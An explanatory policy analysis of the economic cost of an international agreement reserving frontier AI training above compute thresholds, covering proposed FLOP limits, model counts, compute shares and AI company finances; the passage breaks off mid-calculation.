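# What a reserved frontier tier of AI would cost, and how the cost affects acceptance by states and companies

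## What a reserved tier is and where its line might run

A reserved tier of artificial intelligence is the set of AI activities that an international agreement would close to national governments and private companies, either by banning the activities or by leaving them to an international body. Everything outside the tier stays open, though some activities may need a permit. The line is the rule that decides which activities fall inside the tier. Most proposals base it on the amount of computing used to build an AI model. Some add limits on how fast a group of chips may run, and one also closes certain kinds of research.

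People who propose such agreements worry mainly about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all intellectual tasks, and about losing control of it. Whether they are right is a separate dispute. A government or company that receives such a proposal also has to ask what it would give up, which depends heavily on where the reserved tier begins.

### The division of 1946

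The model for this kind of arrangement is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 plan for how nations might control atomic energy together. Early that year, a US government committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants for the plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of its technical thinking. The State Department published the report that March.

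Lilienthal's group sorted atomic work into "dangerous" and "safe". The dangerous category covered uranium and thorium mining, plants that make plutonium or concentrate uranium-235 in amounts fit for weapons, and all work on atomic explosives. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and run these. Nations and their companies would keep the safe activities: radioactive isotopes for medicine and research, small research reactors, and power reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, which the Authority had mixed with other isotopes so that nobody could turn it into a bomb without a large and conspicuous plant. Although they counted as safe, the power reactors would still need a licence and some supervision.

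The consultants considered letting nations run the dangerous plants under inspection, but expected this to fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power can also enrich it for weapons, so an inspector at a lawful national plant would have to catch small diversions from a large flow of material or judge the owner's intentions. Rivalry would make this worse, since every nation would have good reason to accumulate ore and plants in case the agreement broke down. The consultants also doubted that policing other people's factories, which is dull work, would attract or keep scientists good enough to spot a clever evasion. An authority that did the development itself would already employ such people.

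Reserving the dangerous work meant that an inspector no longer had to prove intent. If no nation was allowed to run a separation plant, any national separation plant was itself a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

The Soviet Union rejected the plan that grew out of the report, and the division never took effect. The technical basis for the line also weakened. Scientists qualified the claim about denatured fuel within weeks, and later work showed that plutonium from ordinary power reactors can be used to make a bomb. The consultants had expected the Authority to redraw the line as knowledge grew.

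With AI too, the more activity a line reserves, the more danger it may keep out of reach and the more it costs those who would have done the work. In 1946 the reserved side held hardly any commerce, because nobody had yet built a power station that ran on uranium. But much of the AI work that the proposals would reserve is already a business, which makes a big difference to the cost.

### Training, inference and FLOP

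A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers until the model performs well. The first stage is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from huge datasets. Any later training is called post-training, and it can teach the model to follow instructions or reason through a problem in steps, for example. Inference means running the finished model to answer users or do tasks, without changing its parameters.

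The final training run produces the released model. Research compute covers that run, the many experiments developers do before it, and the generation of synthetic training data.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) separates the two measures because total FLOP hints at what a model may be able to do, while speed shows what a group of chips could train. The usual reference for speed is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An H100-equivalent is that much computing capacity on any type of chip.

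*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a rough conversion between compute and chips that helps with the figures below. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, finishing in 100 days would take about 120 H100s for 10^24 FLOP, 1,200 for 10^25 and 120,000 for 10^27. The weakest assumption is that the chips work at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers throughout. Scher and colleagues call that "realistic but optimistic", so real runs would probably need more chips.

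### The lines on offer

The draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has the lowest training limit: no one may run a training process above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which the draft defines to include any further training of a model that predates the agreement. People could therefore keep using existing large models but could not improve them much.

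Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computing it takes to reach a dangerous level of capability. They set the limit low because of this uncertainty and because better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability.

The next figure up is 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, lists it as the strict limit in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. But that proposal mentions 10^25 only once, as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and that would "trigger higher scrutiny", and it leaves the actual ceiling to a future governance body. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the survey may reflect what the proposal's team had in mind. The figure is still useful as a line to cost because it falls between the extremes, but the proposal does not set it as a ban.

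According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two proposals would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licences from 10^25. One is *A Narrow Path* (2025), which Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote with others. Miotti had made an early proposal for a cap in treaty form in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), but the 10^27 figure comes from the later plan. The other is *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023), an essay by a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. An appendix to the essay works through an example with limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference. The example begins with the US government asking companies to stop larger runs and hinting to other countries that the pause could end if they do not follow.

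| Line | Proposal | Closed to national and private developers | Monitored or licensed | Chip speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low training limit | Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | From 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents together only in monitored sites |
| Middle training limit | Al Ramiah and colleagues, on the survey's reading | Training above 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No firm figure |
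| High training limit | Miotti and co-authors, *A Narrow Path* | Training above 10^27 FLOP | From 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence from 10^17 |
| High training limit | Aguirre | Training above 10^27 FLOP | From 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence from 10^18 |
| Limit on the share of compute spent on research | None of the eight in the survey | No figure | No figure | Not applicable |
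| Ban on research that raises capability | Scher and colleagues | Topics that an international technical body lists as prohibited | Topics that it lists as controlled | Not applicable |

The limits in the chip-speed column can apply where those in the training columns do not. A speed of 10^19 FLOP per second takes about 10,000 H100s, and 10^20 takes about 100,000. A company that trains no models may run that many chips to serve its customers. A limit on everything inside one data centre would therefore apply to ordinary commercial service, while a limit on a single running AI system would probably apply to far less.

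A limit on the share of compute spent on research would restrict small experiments as well as large runs. A cap on any one run leaves a developer free to carry out thousands of smaller experiments. A developer could also evade the cap through what Al Ramiah and colleagues call task splitting, which means dividing a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap. No draft text proposes a limit on the research share, but it belongs in the table as a possibility whose cost is worth estimating.

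The research ban addresses another weakness of a fixed threshold, which is that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which it falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run just under 10^24 FLOP three years after an agreement would achieve what took about 2.7×10^25 at the start. The draft therefore bans research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, but allows work on particular applications. It also lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the change needs the consent of both the United States and China. A state that agrees to 10^24 may therefore later face a lower limit, in which case any cost estimate that treats the original figure as permanent will be too low.

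A lower line also requires more monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, chiefly because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. By the conversion above, a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs roughly one such container, while a run of 10^27 needs a site that is hard to hide. The threshold of 10,000 rests on a single open study, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. An owner who tries to conceal a site may also be able to hide a much larger one. Still, it seems clear that smaller sites are harder to find, which explains why the draft with the lowest training limit also has the strictest rule on unmonitored chips.

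### Where known models fall

Four models whose training compute is roughly known show the scale of these numbers. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI, an outside research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates about 2×10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), 4.6×10^26 for xAI's Grok 3 (2025) and 5×10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (2025).

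All four models are above 10^24. DeepSeek-V3 is below 10^25, and GPT-4 exceeds that line by only a factor of two, a small margin given how rough the estimate is. None of them reaches 10^27. Scher and colleagues describe their limit as slightly below the size of models near the state of the art in August 2025, with DeepSeek-V3 as the example. That description fits DeepSeek-V3, which is at three times the limit, but Grok 4 was also out by then and is at about 500 times the limit.

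The top of the table is incomplete because no public estimate of training compute has been found for the closed frontier models of 2026. Grok 4 had reached half of 10^27 FLOP in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs were growing four to five times a year, and if that pace held, some developer passed 10^27 around the start of 2026. If growth slowed, the highest line may still reserve only runs that nobody has made, and accepting it would mean giving up only future plans and option value, the worth of being able to do something later.

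### Banned, reserved or monitored

How much companies and states lose under a given threshold depends on what happens above it. A ban stops the work for everyone while it lasts, and Scher and colleagues discuss a halt that could last decades. Reserving the work for an international body lets it continue. Companies lose the ownership and the profit, and governments lose exclusive control but may still share in the results. The parties also have to agree on who pays for the body, where it is based, and who may use what it builds. A country with no leading AI company might even gain from a reservation compared with the present, but would hardly gain from a ban.

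The training limits in the table are initially bans. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a true reservation for AI, in which a Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at about human level across all fields.) A ban can also be followed by a reservation. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their proposed halt.

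Their halt also costs less because owners may keep their chips and go on running existing models, provided that inspectors can check how they are used. Lilienthal's group would have been uneasy about that, since it leaves the dangerous equipment in national and private hands. But the draft partly borrows the group's remedy by treating any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors need not prove a motive.

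Below the ban, developers may pursue an activity if they tell someone. The lightest version is a duty to report. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP. The company may carry on, but it must then meet further requirements for testing and risk management. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) studies the use of such thresholds under the Act. The main burdens are paperwork, compliance staff and some loss of secrecy.

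"Monitored" can mean much more than this. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer who wants to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must hand over its code, open its data to supervised inspection and use only approved methods. It must then wait for written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a draft treaty with the same FLOP thresholds but a milder procedure. Developers report to an international agency before they start and may proceed if it does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. A university laboratory might accept the second procedure but abandon its training plans under the first.

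Exceptions also change the cost. Both drafts allow permits for larger runs in fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. In the website's version, the treaty's executive council grants them by a two-thirds vote. In the other, the technical body grants them unless the United States or China vetoes the decision, so a company's exemption depends on relations between the two countries.

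## How much AI computing and investment lies above each line

The easiest way to measure what a line would close off is to count the models above it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI forecast how many models will have passed various training compute limits by the end of each year up to 2028. They had regulation in mind rather than a ban, but the count is the same for both.

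### Models above each line

Kumar and Manning use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, it cost more than $1 million to train or over a million people use it each month. They first project the total computing that AI will use, which they expect to grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with weights they call subjective. They then assume that 40% of this computing goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes by assuming that the 2023 pattern will continue. That year, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, and most of the rest went into models in the next factor of ten down. They ran the calculation a thousand times with varied inputs, which gave the medians below,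 with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Training compute | By end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The median forecast is that two models will have passed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 27 by the end of 2028. A ban at that level signed at the end of 2026 might cost almost nothing at first and still stop about 25 models in its first two years. Over the same period, a ban at 10^26 would stop about 57 models and a ban at 10^25 about 88. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another. But counting only new models fits the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would let owners keep the models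 they already have and block the ones that would have followed.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar forecast by a different method. It starts with the cost of the largest computing cluster and uses chip prices and the length of a training run to calculate how many FLOP the cluster can deliver. It then uses past patterns to estimate how far below that size the year's other notable models will fall. If current trends continue, there will be about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, according to the forecast. The 2030 figure is very uncertain. It falls to 61 if spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and only one or two developers keep up, and rises to 528 if the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and dozens of models come close to the frontier.

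Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24, close to Epoch AI's 30. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. When Kumar and Manning ran their model on the years 2020 to 2023, its ranges contained every actual count, but this was an easy test because they had fitted the model to data that included those years.

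Epoch AI's latest actual count is 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 are probably but not certainly below the line. The newest models on the list came out around mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for late 2026. It also roughly matches what the forecast implies for mid-2025, given its medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025.

The forecast for 10^26 is much harder to check. Its median was seven models above that line by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates put at least three there: Grok 3, Grok 4 and the US company Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though Epoch AI calls its estimate for Opus 4 speculative. Developers may have trained fewer very large models than expected, or they may have published too little for anyone to tell. Where details are missing, Epoch AI often infers training compute from a model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

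Neither headline forecast covers the lowest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP. Kumar and Manning count 19 notable models above it at the end of 2023. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23, so the number above 10^24 was probably between several dozen and a few hundred. Only 156 of those 324 models were notable, so counts of notable models leave out more models as the limit gets lower. Epoch AI also counts a model and its post-trained versions as one. The draft with the 10^24 limit restricts post-training separately, so it would stop projects that appear in neither forecast.

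Counting models also treats a cheap run and an enormous one as equal. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that turns FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For ordinary pre-training, Denain and Wu assume a chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves) of 15 to 35%. A run of 10^24 FLOP then costs about $1.2 million to $5.6 million. The cost rises in proportion to the compute, so a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12 million to $56 million and a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion.

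Utilisation is probably the weakest assumption, since it varies between developers and they seldom publish it. The formula can be checked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic's chief executive says cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.6×10^25 FLOP, for which the formula gives at least $43 million, so the low end of the range may be more realistic. In any case, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would cover projects that a small company can afford, while a limit of 10^27 would affect only developers able to spend a billion dollars or more on a single run.

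### The reserved share of computing

To see how much of the world's AI computing the reserved tier would contain, multiply three fractions:

reserved share = (frontier developers' share of world AI compute) × (fraction they spend on research) × (fraction of research spending that goes into final training runs)

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five US developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Together they had about 6.1 million.

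The world total of AI chips in operation depends on how long new chips take to install. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months after sale, or about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the capacity in operation.

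OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. According to Denain and Wu, it spent 9.6% of its research computing budget on the final runs of released models in 2024. The result is 1.8% with 16 million chips running (0.383 × 0.5 × 0.096) and 2.5% with 12 million (0.511 × 0.5 × 0.096). Denain and Wu also give the final-run share for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and using those shares produces higher results.

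| What the agreement closes | Share of world AI compute if 16 million H100-equivalents were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs, at OpenAI's ratio of 9.6% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Final runs, at Z.ai's ratio of 12.3% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Final runs, at MiniMax's ratio of 22.6% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| All research by the five developers | 19% | 26% |

At OpenAI's ratio, final training runs used the equivalent of about 290,000 H100s. Research as a whole used about 3.1 million, and inference used about another 3.1 million.

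The formula has no FLOP limit and treats every final run as closed. For the lower lines this is nearly right. In Kumar and Manning's data, the fraction of training compute that goes into models below a given size is roughly that size divided by the size of the largest model. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is still Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. On that basis, about 0.2% of the compute in final runs lies below 10^24, about 2% below 10^25 and about 20% below 10^26. Raising a ban from 10^24 to 10^25 would therefore spare many models but hardly any of the computing now spent on final runs. Raising it to 10^27 would spare all of that computing, unless someone has already done a run above that line. If the largest run is now 2×10^27, for example, a ban at 10^27 would still close about half.

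The low line would also stop some experiments. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing other than final runs, and an experiment of 10^24 FLOP costs only a few million dollars, so some of OpenAI's experiments were very likely larger than that. The formula counts all experiments as permitted, which makes its result for a 10^24 ban too low. It is hard to know by how much, because developers rarely publish the sizes of their experiments.

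### How firm the inputs are

The even split between research and inference describes one company in one year. OpenAI spent a larger share on research in 2024, and Anthropic does so now. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference, which makes research about 60% of the total. The prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing gives figures for the first half of 2026. Using these, Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill went on serving customers, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Since internal use includes staff running Claude for everyday work, the research share may be somewhat lower than 66%.

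If all five developers gave research 66% of their compute, closing research would affect 25 to 34% of world AI compute instead of 19 to 26%, and closing final runs alone would affect 2.4 to 3.2%. Google and Meta together account for over 40% of the five developers' capacity, and neither has disclosed how it divides its share between research and inference.

The ratio for final runs comes from 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing, including roughly $500 million on final runs. Its budget has grown a lot since then, and the ratio may have changed. Newer evidence comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the training compute of the models each company released, assuming a three-month delay between spending and release. But both companies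 are far smaller than OpenAI. Over the year studied, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million.

MiniMax's high ratio also depends heavily on one video-generation model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of its estimated training costs. Without the Hailuo models, the ratio falls to about 12%, but that is too low because Denain and Wu could remove those models from the cost of final runs but not from the research total. They point out that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works, so they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger fraction on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. With data from three companies and wide margins of error, the safest estimate seems to be that final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of research spending.

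Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of all AI computing trains released models. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures, which imply about 5% for OpenAI itself and less for the world as a whole. The lower figure deserves more weight here because it comes from reported spending at three companies, while the 40% comes from an earlier forecast of how developers would use their chips. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that public estimates of the allocation vary widely.

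Denain and Wu warn that a share of spending is not the same as a share of FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for more than 9.6% of the operations on OpenAI's research chips. This affects the formula less than it might seem, because the other inputs measure chip capacity and a developer pays to rent a chip whether or not it is busy. Spending is therefore a fair guide to how much capacity a ban would free, though not to how many operations it would prevent.

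The capacity estimates for individual developers vary in quality. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix matched Nvidia's sales, which gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI had to judge how much of the parent company's hardware each lab gets, and its range for DeepMind runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million. Adding up the low ends for all five developers gives 4.3 million and the high ends 8.8 million, though the estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too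 low.

The formula leaves out some computing. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which may take computing equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's capacity. Including it would raise the five developers' share of the world total but lower the fraction they spend on research, so the amount of reserved computing would stay the same. Leaving out Chinese developers is more serious. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only companies based in the United States, but an international agreement would also close frontier research in China, so the formula undercounts the computing that the agreement would reserve.

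The shares have probably risen since the end of 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put Anthropic's computing costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The capacity of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI sees some signs that this growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before a new generation of chips.

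These growth rates do not translate directly into a new share, because spending and capacity are different measures and the price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026. If, for example, the five developers quadrupled their capacity during 2026 while the world total tripled, as it did in 2025, their share would rise by a third, to between 51% and 68%. With the other inputs unchanged, their final runs would take 2.5 to 3.3% of world AI compute, and all their research 26 to 34%. The developers cannot keep growing faster than the world total for long. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of world capacity and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years.

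### What the share leaves out

A ban on final runs would free only 2 to 3% of the world's AI computing, but developers would lose a larger share of their work, because most frontier experiments exist to prepare for a final run. A developer tests a training method at small scale to find out whether it will work at large scale, and generates synthetic data to train the next model. OpenAI spent about nine dollars on this sort of work in 2024 for every dollar it spent on final runs. Without a large run to follow, much of this work would have no buyer and no use, even though the agreement would still permit it.

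Under a cap on the size of training runs, some experiments would keep their value and a few would become more valuable. Developers who may not train above 10^25 FLOP would have a strong reason to find out how to get a better model from 10^25, and work on making inference cheaper would continue. So the share of computing that loses its purpose is probably between the figure for final runs and the 19 to 26% for all frontier research. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, removing one of the main reasons to experiment below the cap. Under that draft, the share would therefore be close to the upper figure, or above it if Chinese developers are included.

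The height of the line also affects how much experimental work a ban would disrupt. A developer whose next model needs 5×10^26 FLOP could continue nearly all its experiments under a ban at 10^27. A ban at 10^24 would limit it to runs five hundred times smaller than the one it was preparing for, and experiments at intermediate sizes would no longer have a larger run to prepare for.

The formula also measures computing at one moment, while builders plan for several years of growth. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example, which would mean adding about 10. It also estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, so 10 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion. The 12 is the least certain input, because "low double-digit" could mean more or less.

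Lenders have financed some of this growth before there was income to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt tied to Anthropic's data-centre plans, much of which lenders provided before the company's revenue rose sharply. They were betting on future models, so an agreement that stopped those models would reduce the value of their investment, regardless of what share of existing chips was doing final runs when it took effect.

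But growth might slow even without an agreement. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers use most of the available computing, they could keep quadrupling their capacity only if the world more than doubled its AI investment every year. It thinks that would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. If investors' plans were going to fail anyway, not all of the cancelled data centres would count as a cost of the agreement.

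### Capital expenditure

In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's expected AI capital expenditure by hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre networks, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI says their capital expenditure grows by about 70% a year. Working back from the 2026 figure at that rounded rate gives roughly $410 billion for 2025. Counting other builders as well, Epoch AI expected total AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. It also expected the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

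If new capacity were used like the capacity that existed at the end of 2025, final runs would account for about $13 billion to $17 billion of the $700 billion, and all research by the five developers for about $130 billion to $180 billion. That assumption is weak because the leading developers are taking a growing share of new capacity, which makes these figures too low. But the figures also treat the whole $700 billion as new computing, which makes them too high, since part of it pays for leases, power contracts and upkeep of existing systems.

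How much of this money an agreement would waste depends on whether the money is already spent and whether the assets it buys have other uses. Money already spent on training and experiments, such as the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, is a sunk cost with or without an agreement. A ban would take away the chance to profit from what OpenAI learned, which could be worth more or less than $5 billion.

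Spending on data centres is also largely sunk, but the buildings and chips remain usable. A one-gigawatt site that cost $38 billion up front costs about $0.9 billion a year to operate. Once it exists, the owner will want to keep it running for almost any customer whose payments cover that annual cost. A ban on frontier training would therefore be more likely to lower rents than leave sites empty. The owners would bear the loss first. The five largest hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing they use.

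AI chips can move to new users quickly when other customers want them. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal shows that a large site can move from one developer to another. It is less clear evidence that research sites could be used outside frontier AI, because Anthropic also trains frontier models. But Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so some of the chips would probably have gone to inference anyway.

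The five developers' frontier research used about 3.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all those chips had instead become available at once for inference and other uses, the capacity for those uses would have grown by roughly 24 to 34%. World capacity tripled during 2025, so ordinary growth would have added that much in two to three months. This suggests a sharp, temporary fall in chip rents rather than years of idle chips. The calculation assumes that demand keeps growing at its old pace. Demand might grow more slowly if models stopped improving, because much of the recent demand came from people who wanted the newest models.

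Reuse also depends on the agreement's terms. If it limited the speed of whole data centres, an owner might have to split up a site or shut part of it before using the chips to serve customers.

Some future spending is already under contract. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* recounts a Reuters report from September 2026 that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. About 80% of that, or roughly $414 billion, was either non-cancellable or owed whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Other estimates of the company's deals reach about $800 billion, but they include potential spending on different terms, so the figures are not comparable.

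If an agreement barred Anthropic's planned use of the computing capacity, the company would still owe the $414 billion unless its contracts or a new law released it, and it could lose most of that sum. Much of the money would be a transfer to its suppliers, who might then rent the same chips to someone else. The loss to the world as a whole would be the difference between what the capacity would have been worth to Anthropic and what its next user would pay.

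Anthropic could presumably still cancel the remaining 20%, about $104 billion. Hyperscalers may also be able to cancel much of the building they would do in later years, although companies do not publish a total for what they could still cancel. Cancelling this spending wastes no chips and breaks no contracts. Investors lose the profit they expected from frontier AI, minus whatever they can earn by investing the money elsewhere. An agreement that takes effect several years after states announce it would let companies cancel more of their spending, provided they do not respond to the announcement by building faster.

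## What AI companies would lose and which limits they have accepted

Investors value an AI company mainly for the income they expect from models it has not yet built. Most of the proposed lines would let a company keep selling its existing models, which provide its current income, but would take away much of that expected income.

### Revenue and valuations in late 2026

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The company's filings show revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. The 2025 figure is audited but the 2026 figure probably is not, because US securities rules require an independent auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the interim ones.

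OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and most of its figures come from journalists' unnamed sources. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, according to one person familiar with the quarter cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts the operating loss for that quarter at $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in share-based pay.

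| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion (audited) | About $13 billion (press report) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion (company filing) | About $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.57 billion (company filing) | $10.9 billion before share-based pay (unnamed source) |
| Run rate | $68 billion (third quarter times four) | $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) |
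| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at the listing price | $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round |

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so neither company has yet earned the sums in that row in a twelve-month period. The two rows of revenue are also hard to compare. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

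Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. At that price, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.1 trillion for existing shares and $1.5 trillion fully diluted, including shares that staff and others are due to receive. The price was 45% higher by December, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which would make the fully diluted value about $2.2 trillion. Even at the listing price, investors were paying 22 times Anthropic's run rate, and OpenAI's investors paid 25 times OpenAI's. These prices make sense only if revenue or profit margins grow a great deal.

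### What a freeze would do to the accounts

Suppose an agreement bans training more capable AI models but lets everyone keep running the ones they have. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 finances allows a rough calculation of the effect. Revenue was $4.5 billion and expenses were $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on research compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else.

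loss without research compute = $9.7 billion − $4.1 billion − $4.5 billion = $1.1 billion

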